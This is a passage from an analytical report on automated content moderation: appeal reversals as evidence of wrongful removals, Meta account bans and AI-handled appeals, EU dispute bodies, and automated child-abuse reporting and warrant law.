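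The platform has to count the correct removals from every route, which is harder than tracing reversals back to a list. It may remove hate speech by using a classifier, matching copies and closing whole accounts. If T includes only the classifier's removals, the ceiling will be too low and the platform will look worse than it is.

The ceiling can also be too high to be useful. Facebook reported that in the second half of 2025 it took 155,213 actions after users' notices of illegal content and 171.8 million on its own initiative. Treating each of those notices as a missed violation gives a recall ceiling of 99.9 percent, while Facebook estimated its recall at 52 percent. Including ordinary reports of rule-breaking, which the notices leave out, would lower the ceiling, but the example shows that a small number of reports can provide little information about the violations nobody reports.

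People may also stop pursuing a report because they never learn that they can challenge the platform's answer. KPMG, an accounting firm, compared the independent audits that the DSA requires. It found that in 43 percent of the audit reports for 2024/2025, auditors gave a negative opinion on compliance with the duty to tell people promptly what happened to their report and how to contest the outcome.

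Agarwal and colleagues have not tested either bound on a platform's records, and they acknowledge that the floor would be of little use if reversals were far below every platform's error limit. This may be true of Google Shopping, where reversals put the floor below 0.05 percent and no company is likely to promise a lower error rate than that. The method is more promising where many people appeal, as on TikTok. But it depends on numbers from an appeals process that the platform itself runs, and this weakness matters a great deal when platforms replace their reviewers.

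### Fewer reversals can mean worse appeals

In the first quarter of 2020, Instagram restored 16,200 posts it had removed for child nudity and exploitation, which suggests that at least 1.6 percent of those removals were wrongful. In the second quarter, when appeals had almost disappeared, it restored ten, which lowers that minimum to 0.002 percent. Measured this way, the rate of wrongful removals fell by a factor of almost 800 just as Instagram lost many of its reviewers.

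A platform can get a similar effect without abolishing appeals. Suppose it makes 1,000,000 removals, of which 50,000 are wrong. With a simple form, 20,000 users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, as do 20,000 who did break the rules. A longer form deters half of the first group and nine-tenths of the second. Human reviewers catch 80 percent of the mistakes they review, while software similar to the system that made the removals detects only 20 percent. Neither the reviewers nor the software restores any post that broke the rules.

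| Appeals process | Appeals | Reversals | Reversal rate | Floor on wrongful removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple form, human reviewers | 40,000 | 16,000 | 40% | 1.6% |
| Simple form, software | 40,000 | 4,000 | 10% | 0.4% |
| Longer form, human reviewers | 12,000 | 8,000 | 67% | 0.8% |
| Longer form, software | 12,000 | 2,000 | 17% | 0.2% |

The true error rate is 5 percent in every row. If the platform had promised to keep wrongful removals below 1 percent, only the appeals in the first row would show that it had broken the promise. Automating the appeals makes the platform look four times better on both measures, while 12,000 more users lose posts they should have got back. The longer form raises the reversal rate even though the platform corrects half as many mistakes.

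Software could handle appeals better than this. If it recognised 95 percent of the mistakes, reversals would rise to 19,000 and the floor to 1.9 percent, so a platform that improved its appeals would seem to have become less accurate. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a fall in reversals always needs an explanation and is never an improvement in itself. They also ask platforms to publish how many removals were open to appeal. If users can appeal only 2 percent of removals, the floor can't rise above 2 percent, however many mistakes the software makes.

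### What happened when Reddit users had to fill in a form

The longer form in the table is based on an idea from *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023), which tested it in a randomised experiment on r/pics, a Reddit community with more than 29 million members. Volunteer moderators there can ban people from posting, and banned users can appeal by messaging them. Over four months in 2022, 438 users appealed this way, while a bot asked another 442 to fill in a form before their appeal went to a moderator. The form asked why they had been banned, what explained their behaviour, what they might do differently and which of five comments the community would allow. Those who finished it typically took about five minutes.

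Of the 442 users who had to fill in the form, 311 (70 percent) abandoned their appeals, so moderators never saw them. Moderators still granted almost as many appeals in this group as in the other, 42 compared with 48. They granted 32 percent of the appeals they saw from this group, compared with 11 percent from the other. Users were randomly assigned to fill in the form, so there is no reason to think that the bans in one group were less justified. The success rate was higher because the form changed which appeals the moderators saw.

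Atreja and colleagues take the similar number of successful appeals as a sign that the form mainly put off people with poor cases. Their other results give this some support. Only 9 percent of users whose first message was abusive completed the form, compared with 33 percent of the others. Users whose first message resembled appeals that moderators had granted were also more likely to finish. The form also raised the share of appeals moderators replied to, from 60 to 80 percent of those they saw, which is a benefit where there are more appeals than people to read them.

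However, the experiment was too small to show that the form did no harm. The difference between 48 and 42 could easily be chance, but the results are also consistent with the form having eliminated about half of the successful appeals. Atreja and colleagues write that the users who gave up were either insincere or abusive, but their data don't establish this, since about 260 of the 311 had sent a first message that the software did not rate as abusive. They acknowledge that the English-language form may have been harder for people with another first language. They also tested the form in only one community.

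A successful appeal on r/pics did not necessarily mean that the ban was a mistake, either. Moderators looked for signs that users had thought about their behaviour, and one said that a stated willingness to follow the rules was enough to lift a ban. Many of the 42 may have been correctly banned and then given a second chance. In the terms used earlier, ε could be very high, so 42 is not a reliable minimum for the number of unjustified bans. The questions might even have been hardest for innocent users, who would have no good answer when asked what they would do differently.

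A platform that adds steps to its appeals may therefore lose the cases it most needs to see, and lose more of them from some groups than from others. Agarwal and colleagues state that their method cannot detect discrimination and gives less protection to people who appeal less. A random sample does not have this problem. People who checked a sample of the contributions that Google Maps had moderated automatically found that 94 percent of decisions in Norwegian were correct, but only 72 percent in Maltese. Appeals would reveal such a gap only if enough Maltese speakers complained.

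The same approach would work for abandoned appeals. The moderators of r/pics never looked at the 311 appeals that users abandoned when faced with the form. If they had judged a random hundred of these without knowing that the users had given up, they would have had direct evidence of how many deserved to succeed. A large platform that lengthens its appeals form could run this check every month at little cost, and could also run it on appeals that its software rejects.

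## Who can get a wrong decision corrected when the appeal is automated too?

An appeal matters more when a user loses a whole account than when a single post is removed, because the user also loses the account's contacts, photographs and customers. In March 2026, Meta notified Camille Hanson that it had flagged her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion. She and her husband used them to run an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta cited its rules on fraud and deception but never said which post had broken them, according to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*. Hanson appealed. A week later, Meta rejected the appeal and told her that it would delete all her information and that she could not ask for another review.

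The New York Times reported in July on several people who had lost their Meta accounts, and The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026) summarises the cases. Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the newspaper intervened. Meta also restored an influencer's account, banned him again days later over copyright, and then reinstated him again.

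Press contact evidently gets a case to someone who can reverse the decision. But journalists can take up only a few cases and will tend to choose people with large followings or striking stories. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

None of this establishes how often Meta bans people wrongly. Michael McConnell, a member of Meta's Oversight Board, writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta disables billions of accounts a year, many of them for entirely legitimate reasons. Even if only one ban in 10,000 were wrong, that would be 100,000 wrongful bans for every billion accounts disabled. Slashdot's *What Made Meta Suddenly Ban Tens of Thousands of Accounts?* reports that Meta denied during an earlier wave of complaints that incorrect suspensions had increased.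 The number of wrongful bans could be very large even without an increase.

### Does a person decide the appeal?

Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts told the Times that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about, and repeated that the newer tools make fewer mistakes than people. If older tools did ban the accounts, these cases are not evidence against the newer ones. But Roberts did not say who or what rejected the appeals.

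Meta's March plan leaves the final decision on these appeals to people, but in an announcement the same day Meta promised only that people would "play a key role". The Next Web writes that Meta announced that AI would handle these appeals, which goes further than either text.

Hanson waited a week, which is consistent with a human reviewer working through a queue. Jasmine Ault's case is harder to reconcile with Meta's position. On 24 September 2026, Ault, from Toronto, found that Meta had shut down her 20-year-old Facebook profile and two Instagram accounts. *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that she could reach only AI chatbots. *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026), citing a CBC report, adds that within minutes of appealing she learned that Meta had closed her case and would accept no further appeal. Meta told her only that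 her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules". A reader who wrote to AARP, an American organisation for older people, also described a permanent ban within minutes of appealing.

To decide Ault's appeal that fast, a person would have had to pick it up almost at once and spend very little time on it. The refusal was therefore likely automated, though the speed does not prove it. The German group HateAid (2025) reasons similarly about TikTok and X, where highly uniform processing times suggest that the platforms automate decisions without labeling them as automated.

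Meta's statement and Ault's account could both be accurate. Software may reject most appeals and pass the rest to people, who make the "final" decision on those. Or a person may formally approve each refusal after seeing little more than the software's recommendation. In either case, Meta could truthfully say that people decide at the last stage, even though many users' cases would never be properly examined.

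Meta's logs could show whether people reviewed these appeals. They should record whether a person opened each appeal, how long that person spent on it, and whether they saw the offending post and the user's explanation. They should also record what the software recommended and how often reviewers disagreed with it. Meta could publish totals without exposing any user's data, and let an outside auditor check the five accounts in the Times and Ault's. If people had opened all six appeals, the next question would be why they upheld the bans that Meta later reversed.

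The chatbots Ault encountered are part of a support system that Meta has been expanding. In December 2025, Meta admitted in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* that its support "hasn't always met expectations". In March, it greatly expanded access to its AI support assistant, which typically answers in under five seconds. The assistant can explain why a post was removed, list the options for appeal and track what happens next. Meta says that most people who gave feedback reported a good experience. The assistant is probably more useful than a help page for someone who has forgotten a password.

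A banned user needs an assistant that can reopen the case, but giving it that power is risky because the rightful owner and a thief will both claim an account. The Next Web reports that hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts in May 2026. Meta therefore has good reason to limit what the chatbot can do by itself, but those limits make it more important that the chatbot can transfer users to a person.

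### What EU law requires

The Hansons run their business from Portugal, so they should have rights under the DSA that Ault and Rodney lack. Article 20 requires a platform to reverse its decision if a complaint contains enough information to show that the decision was unwarranted. Under Article 20(6), the platform must decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

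The first condition alone would be easy to meet. A manager who watches a dashboard and reads a few dozen cases a week could be said to supervise a system that rejects a million complaints. The second condition is stricter because it applies to the decisions themselves. It most naturally means that a person must contribute something to each decision, although software may sort the complaints, gather the evidence and suggest an answer. Read literally, the rule also stops software from granting a complaint by itself, which could delay the easiest corrections, such as restoring a post after engineers have found a fault.

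However, the article sets no minimum time per complaint and does not define the staff's qualifications. If reviewers had spent two minutes on each of TikTok's 15.4 million complaints from the second half of 2025, the work would have taken about 513,000 hours, or about 570 people working 900 hours each. At ten seconds per complaint, fewer than 50 people could have done it. In both cases a person would take part in every decision, but hardly anyone could read a post, the rule and the user's explanation in ten seconds, especially in a second language.

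To correct mistakes, a reviewer therefore has to know the language and see the user's explanation, though the article spells out neither requirement. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta gives users no way to explain themselves. If so, even a qualified reviewer there has little more information than the software had.

Germany's national coordinator for the DSA received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025, Notebookcheck reports, most commonly about restrictions that platforms had not properly explained. It has opened 26 proceedings, several of them over how platforms explain their decisions or handle complaints internally. A Commission official said that people whose Facebook pages Meta had blocked faced significant difficulties in appealing, according to heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems*. A regulator can force a platform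 to change its process, but the investigation may well take longer than a small business can wait.

### Taking the case outside the platform

A user in the EU whose appeal is refused can go to an out-of-court dispute body, usually for free. The best-documented is Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, which covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. According to RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body*, the centre started with a one-time grant from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board and now charges platforms a fee for each case, but it insists that it is independent of Meta.

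Appeals Centre Europe asks the platform for the disputed content and checks whether the decision followed the platform's own rules. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may rule for the user without reviewing the content, which is called a default decision. From April 2025 to March 2026, the centre received more than 24,000 disputes. About 12,400 of these were within its scope and contained enough information. The results are from its *Transparency Report* (2026), except the number of default decisions for suspensions, which is an estimate based on its other totals.

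| Type of dispute | Eligible disputes | Decided after review | Overturned after review | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account suspended | over 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% | about 5,000 |
| Post removed | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% | about 1,200 |
| Post left up after a report | nearly 5,000 | over 2,100 | 63% | about 1,100 |

Across all types of dispute, the centre overturned 1,714 decisions after a review and upheld 1,193, so users won 59 percent of the reviewed cases. It also made 7,378 default decisions. Counting these as wins would raise users' success rate to 88 percent. The distortion is greatest for suspensions, where users won about 98 percent of disputes if defaults are included but lost almost two-thirds of the few that the centre could review.

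A default decision is evidence that the platform did not cooperate, not evidence of whether the ban was right. The 35 percent figure is also not a reliable error rate for suspensions, because platforms chose which evidence to send and may have sent it mainly where the violation was clear. With over 97 percent of the eligible cases unexamined, the true share of wrongful bans among them could be much higher.

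The platforms' control over the evidence also helps explain the differences between the rows. When a post is still online, the centre can open the link and judge the post itself. Once a platform has removed the post or disabled the account, only the platform can supply the post. The centre asks for the last post that led to a suspension, but platforms often say they can't find it, or send the text of the user's profile instead. In some cases they argue that repeated violations fall outside the law's dispute procedure, an argument the centre rejects. The centre's chief executive, Thomas Hughes, says platforms often cite "operational limitations" (Courthouse News' *Big Tech's moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe's appeals system*).

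This may be partly true, since some platforms do find it hard to trace a decision through their internal systems. But if a platform cannot find the post that led to a ban, it is unclear what its own reviewer looked at during the internal appeal. The centre accepts suspension disputes for six months, so a platform that erases a banned user's data sooner may also destroy the evidence for an outside review.

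Platforms also have little reason to cooperate. The centre's rulings do not bind them, so a platform that sends nothing loses the case but can keep the account closed. If it sends the evidence, it risks a reasoned finding that it was wrong. Requiring platforms to restore the account after every default decision would help people in Hanson's position, but if the reviewed cases are at all typical, it would also return many accounts to people who had broken the rules, including some scammers. A more cautious rule could require the platform to explain to a regulator why it had no evidence, and to keep the relevant posts until the dispute period ends. Platforms, dispute bodies and regulators are now discussing common standards.

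In more than 1,400 reviews of posts reported as hate speech, the centre disagreed with the platform's refusal to remove the post 70 percent of the time. The figure was 83 percent for TikTok and 58 percent for YouTube. Three campaign groups brought over 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about content left up, and groups that specialise in hate speech will usually choose clear examples. The 70 percent figure is good evidence that platforms leave up many posts that break their rules, but it can't be assumed to hold for all the reports they reject. In disputes from digiQ, a Slovak group, the centre overturned 84 percent of the decisions it reviewed. Most of these disputes concerned posts in Slovak, which fits Hughes' view that platforms lack expertise in some languages.

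Very few cases get this far. The centre had 1,738 eligible disputes about TikTok in the whole year, fewer than one for every 8,800 complaints TikTok itself received in just six months of that year. Other bodies also take TikTok cases, but not enough to make such disputes common. Many people probably never hear of the option, and the centre says platforms have made no progress in telling them about it.

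Some of the worst-affected users cannot use the centre because it does not handle cases involving hacked accounts, impersonation, copyright or child sexual abuse material. Rodney's case would have been excluded on two of these grounds even if she had lived in the EU. Excluding abuse material is understandable, because an outside body should not be collecting such images. But it denies independent review to people facing one of the most damaging accusations a platform can make, including some who have never posted such material. Hanson could probably have brought her case, since the centre began accepting disputes about fraud in December 2025. She would then have waited an average of 65 days for a decision, most likely a default one.

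### Winning the ruling and getting the account back

Results from other dispute bodies suggest that the platform's willingness to cooperate matters more than the ruling. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares the first reports of the nine such bodies, which operate in eight EU countries. Eder and Russo work for one of these bodies, User Rights in Berlin, so they have an interest in the system's success, but their figures do not make it look good.

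User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of concluded cases. Missing evidence inflates this figure, as in Dublin. In disputes over restricted content where the platform should have supplied the material, 66 percent of decisions were based on missing information, and nearly all of those favoured the user. When User Rights carried out a full legal review, it rejected the platform's assessment 72.1 percent of the time.

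At User Rights, users got what they asked for in 69 percent of cases against TikTok and 53 percent against LinkedIn, but in fewer than 7 percent against Meta's platforms. The cases may differ in kind, but their merits alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Appeals Centre Europe does not receive consistent data on what platforms do after its rulings. It had made more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three campaign groups but knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out.

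Users sometimes win without a ruling, because the dispute body starts a case by sending the user's explanation to the platform, which can then reverse its decision. This settled 35.8 percent of completed cases at User Rights, including more than half of those involving one platform and about 2 percent of those involving another. The platform could presumably have done the same during its own appeal. For some users, the main value of an outside body may be that it gets someone at the platform to read their explanation.

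Outside the EU, users have fewer formal routes. Some American states are looking into complaints that Meta has improperly locked people out of their accounts, and Boston 25 News advises users to contact their attorney general if Meta's own process fails. Courts can issue binding orders, but enforcing them takes money and persistence. The consumer group CTRL+Z has recorded 154 complaints since 2025 from journalists and news outlets over suspended or blocked accounts, according to LatAm Journalism Review. Its litigation director, Luã Cruz, says Meta often obeys a court order only after higher courts step in and fines make ignoring it too expensive. Cruz opposes Meta in these disputes, but the dispute bodies report similar problems with cooperation.

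### The Oversight Board's account case

Meta's Oversight Board can overturn the removal of a post, but it cannot yet accept a complaint from someone who has lost an account. In June 2026 it decided its first account case, which Meta had referred (Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026)). Meta had permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers after two posts showed a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The Board agreed with the ban but criticised Meta for acting only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. People who are threatened and people who are wrongly banned may therefore both depend on knowing someone at Meta.

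More than 750 public comments met the Board's conditions for submission, and most came from users who did not understand why they had been banned or thought the reason was wrong. Many wrote that Meta had accused them of posting child exploitation content when they had posted nothing like it. Some had opened a new account to pay for Meta Verified, which advertises round-the-clock support, and Meta banned that account for evading the first ban. These reports are unverified and come from people with a grievance, but they come from many countries and closely match the complaints Board members have heard since 2020.

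The Board's main conclusion about appeals is that they are ineffective if they "run the same decision through the same automated process" with the same inputs. It wants users to be able to give written reasons and platforms to disclose the role of automation. It does not ask for a person in every appeal. It expects better AI to improve reviews and would prioritise human review in borderline cases, especially where a single violation leads to a permanent ban. This is weaker than what Article 20(6) requires on its most natural reading. It may also be easier to carry out well, provided that the software can identify borderline cases, since a model that assigns high confidence to a wrong decision will not refer it to a person.

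Meta does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. Before a permanent ban, it only stops them from broadcasting live, which requires more than 1,000 followers. The Board suggests a read-only period as a step in between. This would also limit the damage from errors, because wrongly accused users would keep their photographs and contacts while someone reviewed the case.

The decision contains no formal recommendations because it was a pilot. Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook's AI* (2026) reports that Meta promised to respond within two months.

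### Correcting the system as well as the case

Two of the Board's earlier cases show how an appeal can succeed without fixing the cause of the mistake. In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted pictures of breast cancer symptoms on Instagram as part of an awareness campaign. Meta's rules allowed visible nipples for this purpose, but its software removed the post for nudity because it failed to recognise the words "breast cancer" in Portuguese. Meta restored the post once the Board selected the case, then argued that there was nothing left for the Board to decide.

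The Board decided the case anyway, because other users could lose similar posts the same way. It called for better detection of text in images, notice to users when software made the decision, and access to human review on appeal. Meta later improved its software so that more posts about breast cancer went to a reviewer instead of coming down automatically.

In the other case, a human reviewer mistakenly added a cartoon of police violence in Colombia to one of Meta's matching databases, or banks. The software then removed the cartoon wherever it appeared, including from a post that was 16 months old. Of the users whose posts were removed, 215 appealed, and 98 percent of those appeals succeeded. Yet Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board in 2022.

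Meta's reviewers decided about 210 appeals correctly in this case, but nobody connected those decisions. The Board recommended that Meta re-examine any image in a bank once it attracts many appeals and most of them succeed. This check takes little work, and software could do most of it. For instance, after ten successful appeals against the same image, a rule could stop automatic removals until a person has looked at it.

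That safeguard depends on an appeals process that can overrule the bank. If software decided the appeals by comparing each cartoon with the same database, all 215 would have failed, with no warning of the error. A similar error in a database of child abuse images would be far worse, since one match can be enough for a permanent ban and Appeals Centre Europe would not hear the case. The Board argued in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) that oversight should focus more on the design of automated systems, since software now makes most moderation decisions.

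### Do users think a human decision is fairer?

Many of the banned users asked for a person, but experiments offer only limited evidence that people generally trust human moderation more. In *When AI Moderates Online Content* (2022), Molina and Sundar told 676 participants that AI, a human or both had classified posts containing possible hate speech or suicidal thoughts. On average, participants trusted the AI as much as the human. Trust in the AI was higher among those who thought of software as consistent and lower among those who thought it unable to judge nuance. Letting participants give feedback to the system also increased their trust.

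Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), showed American Facebook users moderation decisions and varied who had supposedly made them. Participants rated expert panels as more legitimate than algorithms or juries of users, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it. A platform therefore can't expect a wrongly banned user to accept the result just because a person confirmed it.

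These participants were judging decisions in an experiment and had not lost a livelihood. Someone in Hanson's position may care much more about reaching a person, and may want one mainly because software has already refused. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios studied a closer case in *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020), where participants contested an unfavourable decision about an account. None of the appeal designs they tested made the decision seem fairer or more trustworthy than having no appeal. In their written appeals, participants disputed the decision but also objected to the use of automation and to inconsistent enforcement, problems that a reviewer of a single case could not have fixed.

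## What happens to reports from users and reports to the police?

Users who report a post want the platform to act, whereas those who appeal think it has gone too far. Someone who finds an intimate picture of themselves online, for example, depends on the platform to deal with their report properly. If the post may be a crime, the platform may also have to report it to the authorities. Automation affects both kinds of report, but there is much better evidence about the reports platforms send than about those they receive.

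### How platforms answer notices

Under the DSA, anyone can notify a platform of content they believe is illegal. Platforms must give priority to notices from trusted flaggers, organisations that a national regulator has recognised for their expertise in illegal content. One trusted flagger, the French association Point de Contact, classified 45,086 pieces of content as illegal in 2025. Platforms and hosting services removed 97 percent of what it reported, but only 64 percent of the intimate images published without consent, according to INHOPE's *Point de Contact Publishes 2025 Transparency Report* (2026).

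An image alone rarely shows whether the person in it consented, so whoever handles the notice has to judge the claim that came with it. If an expert organisation whose reports get priority fails to get about a third of these images removed, a victim writing alone probably does no better. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a process for victims to request removal.

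NCMEC, which runs the CyberTipline, also alerts platforms to child abuse images. It sent more than 170,000 notices in 2025, and its *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives an average of 2.6 days from notice to removal. Yet in *Testimony of Staca Shehan*, NCMEC vice-president Shehan (2026) told a Senate subcommittee that more than 45 percent of the platforms it notified had not removed everything within 12 days. Both figures can be right, because a few large platforms may receive most of the notices and act quickly while hundreds of others do not. The average also leaves out content that is still up, since it has no removal time.

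None of these figures separates notices handled by software from those handled by people, so they can't show whether automation made the answers faster or better. The DSA records don't show this either. Trujillo and colleagues compared the number of actions platforms attributed to notices in the public database with the number in the platforms' own reports.

| Actions after notices, July to December 2025 | Ordinary notices: database | Ordinary notices: report | Trusted flaggers: database | Trusted flaggers: report |
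|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 81,599 | 89,275 | 208 | 476 |
| Snapchat | 1,755,538 | 2,961 | 390 | 407 |
| TikTok | 59,412 | 95,993 | 163 | 120 |
| X | not specified | 388,095 | not specified | 922 |
| YouTube | 210,933 | 418,761 | 1 | 84 |

Snapchat's two figures for ordinary notices differ by a factor of almost 600. It may have counted every in-app report in one record and only formal legal notices in the other. Any estimate of how often Snapchat acts on a notice depends almost entirely on which record it uses.

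Snapchat says that it reviews all trusted-flagger notices without automation. This takes little staff time, since it took only about two actions a day after such notices. X took about 2,100 a day after ordinary notices. A platform short of reviewers could therefore use a few people to review trusted flaggers' notices and automate the rest, which would leave individual users with the less careful process.

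### From a match to an investigator

American law requires a company that knows of child sexual abuse material to report it to the CyberTipline, but does not require platforms to search for it. In *United States of America v. Stephen Johnson*, Judge Pan (2026) follows one such case from the first match to the conviction.

Google matches users' files against hashes of known abuse material, and a trained employee or contractor has viewed the original file behind each hash. The software can flag a video if any part of it matches, even if someone has altered the video slightly or mixed it with harmless footage. Sometimes a person at Google confirms the match before the company reports it, but sometimes the software sends the report by itself.

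In October 2020, the software flagged videos in Stephen Johnson's Google Drive account and sent 19 reports without a human check. NCMEC's computers did a preliminary investigation, also without human input, and forwarded the reports to a police task force in Northern Virginia. The task force passed them to the police in Washington, D.C., where Detective Thomas Sullivan first read them in December. The reports listed about 220 files, all marked as not viewed by any Google employee. Sullivan opened three or four of the files and found that they did show child abuse.

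In many other cases, people at NCMEC examine the files first. Its analysts labelled more than 14.6 million files in 2025 with details such as the child's likely age and any signs of violence. Software then recognises copies of those files in later reports, so analysts can focus on new material. This saves a lot of work, because only 48 percent of the images and 28 percent of the videos that companies submitted were unique. NCMEC also has analysts review an image at least three times before sharing its hash with platforms. These repeated reviews are a sensible precaution against mistakes like the one that put a cartoon into Meta's matching database.

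An analyst can find things in a picture that the software did not look for. In February 2026, NCMEC received images of the abuse of an infant. Staff judged that the images were new and used the image metadata to find a likely address in Louisiana. Police identified the child and arrested the offender within five hours of receiving the referral. In another case, analysts found a boy's school from the logo on a sports uniform.

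### Why an unopened file can need a warrant

NCMEC's analysts can do this work only if the law allows them to open the file. "If the company has not indicated" that it viewed a file before reporting it, "we cannot open it", Shehan said in Tech Oversight Project's *New Meta System Slows Law Enforcement Efforts to Find, Help Victimized Children* (2024). Shehan added that the police then have to serve legal process on the company before they can look at the file.

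The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires the police to get a warrant before they search something private, but it doesn't limit private companies. If a Google employee opens a user's file, that is a private search, and the police may then look at what the employee saw without a warrant. The Supreme Court set out this rule in a case about a package that FedEx staff had opened. Government agents could examine the contents again without a warrant because they learned nothing the staff had not already learned.

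The police may repeat the private search but not go beyond it, so it is important to know which files somebody at the company opened. The CyberTipline form has a place for platforms to record this, according to Techdirt, which cites *Ackerman* and *Wilson* as rulings on files that nobody at the platform had opened.

The main objection is that somebody at the company often has seen the material, in another user's copy. If two files are identical, a detective who opens the second learns nothing that the reviewer of the first did not know. Federal appeals courts, which each cover a group of states, disagree about this argument. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits accept it for exact matches, but the Second, Fourth and Ninth require a warrant even then. The courts were still divided in 2026, when the Fourth Circuit took its position. Police in Texas, under the Fifth Circuit, may be able to open a matched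 file without a warrant, while police in California, under the Ninth, need one for the same file.

Johnson's case was harder because Google's software also flags inexact matches. His files might have been altered versions of known videos, or might have contained other footage that nobody at Google had seen. Pan wrote that the judges knew of no court that had accepted an inexact match as enough to open a file without a warrant. They left the question open and assumed that Sullivan had needed a warrant when he first opened the files.

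That matters for newer detection systems. Platforms want to catch altered copies, and they use classifiers to find abuse images that no database contains. When a classifier flags a new image, no employee has viewed any copy of it, so the argument about identical files doesn't apply. New images are also the most urgent, since they may show a child whom someone is still abusing, as in Louisiana. Human review before the report is therefore most valuable for the images that only classifiers can find.

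The delay would remain even if the classifier were always right, because police in some states would still need a judge's approval to open the files it sends. The Decoder's *AI-generated child abuse reports delay investigations* reports that getting a warrant can take days or weeks, that evidence may disappear in the meantime, and that automated reports often lack the details needed to obtain a warrant. These are accounts of what can happen, not measurements of how long cases take.

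Johnson's case shows how the missing review can complicate an investigation. Sullivan first drafted an application to search the whole Google Drive account, using what he had seen in the videos. A prosecutor told him to seek a warrant to open the reported files instead, without relying on what he had already seen. A magistrate judge found enough evidence for a warrant but refused to sign one, reasoning that Sullivan didn't need it. Sullivan then opened all the files and used them to obtain warrants for the Drive account and Johnson's home. Police arrested Johnson in October 2021, a year after the match.

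The reports waited about two months before Sullivan read them, and he then had to investigate the case, so the lack of a reviewer does not explain the whole year. But the dispute over the files lasted until July 2026, when the appeals court upheld the conviction and the 90-month prison sentence. The court allowed the evidence because Sullivan had later asked for a warrant without using what he had seen, and had relied in good faith on the magistrate's answer. An officer who never went to a judge could not count on the same result. There would have been little to dispute if someone at Google had already opened the few videos that Sullivan first viewed.

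Senior Judge Randolph agreed with the result but would have ruled that no warrant was necessary, because Google had told Johnson that it might scan his files and report abuse material, so he could not reasonably expect privacy. Randolph compared the software to a dog trained to smell drugs, since people train both and neither is human. The comparison fits the software's detection better than the disputed step, in which a detective opened the files, because a dog's alert leaves the bag closed.

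The warrant rule also protects people whom the software has wrongly flagged. Without it, a police officer could look through someone's private family photographs because of a false match that no one had checked. A reviewer at the company would also intrude on the user's privacy, but could stop the report before the user's name reached the police.

Platforms may be able to prevent most of the delay by having a person open one flagged file per account. Investigators should then be able to open that file without a warrant and use it to get a warrant for the rest. Sullivan needed to see only three or four of Johnson's 220 files to draft his first application. Reviewers would also see far less disturbing material than if they had to confirm every match.

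### The million reports that Amazon took back

Amazon's 2025 reports show how badly an automated system can perform when nobody checks its results. The company scans public web data for known child abuse material before training AI models on it. That year it removed 1,098,047 suspected items and reported them to the CyberTipline. Amazon (2026) told Senator Chuck Grassley in a letter of 22 April that people at the company later reviewed the items and confirmed only 4,376. The company retracted the other 1,093,671 reports.

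The precision of the automated reports was therefore 0.4 percent, or one correct report in about 250. Amazon had set the system up this way to avoid missing anything. A spokesperson said that the company used "an over-inclusive threshold" that produced many false positives, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026). That threshold is reasonable for filtering training data, because wrongly discarding a harmless picture has almost no consequences. Amazon's mistake was to also use it for reports to a clearinghouse that serves the police.

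These reports did not accuse anyone with an Amazon account, since the material came from the web. NCMEC found that none contained usable information about a victim or offender, and a company representative explained that Amazon had designed the system not to keep such information. Even the 4,376 correct reports were of no use to the police until Amazon added web addresses where it could.

The reports also misled the public. Amazon had marked them as connected to generative AI. When NCMEC published figures for the first half of 2025, which included 380,000 of these reports, the New York Times presented the total as a flood of abuse material made by AI. The correct explanation took about six months to come out, according to Stanford CIS. The reports concerned suspected material in training data, and almost all of them were wrong.

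Amazon did better where people were involved. Its photo storage service also uses software to match images against known abuse material, but reviewers verify the matches. The service reported 21,437 images in 2025. Hotlines such as NCMEC also sent Amazon 676 notifications. Amazon found that 595 of these, or 88 percent, concerned abuse material, and acted on hotline notifications in an average of 1.22 days. The comparison is not entirely fair, because hotlines pass on suspicious material that someone has already noticed, while the training-data system scanned billions of items. But Amazon already had experience with human review and could have foreseen that the training-data system would need it.

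Checking the 1.1 million items would not have been especially expensive. At ten seconds each, it would have taken about 3,050 hours, or 380 eight-hour shifts. Amazon has since decided to have people confirm material from the public web before reporting it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. It has also added filters that it says greatly reduce false positives, so reviewers should have fewer items to check.

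### What the 2025 totals count

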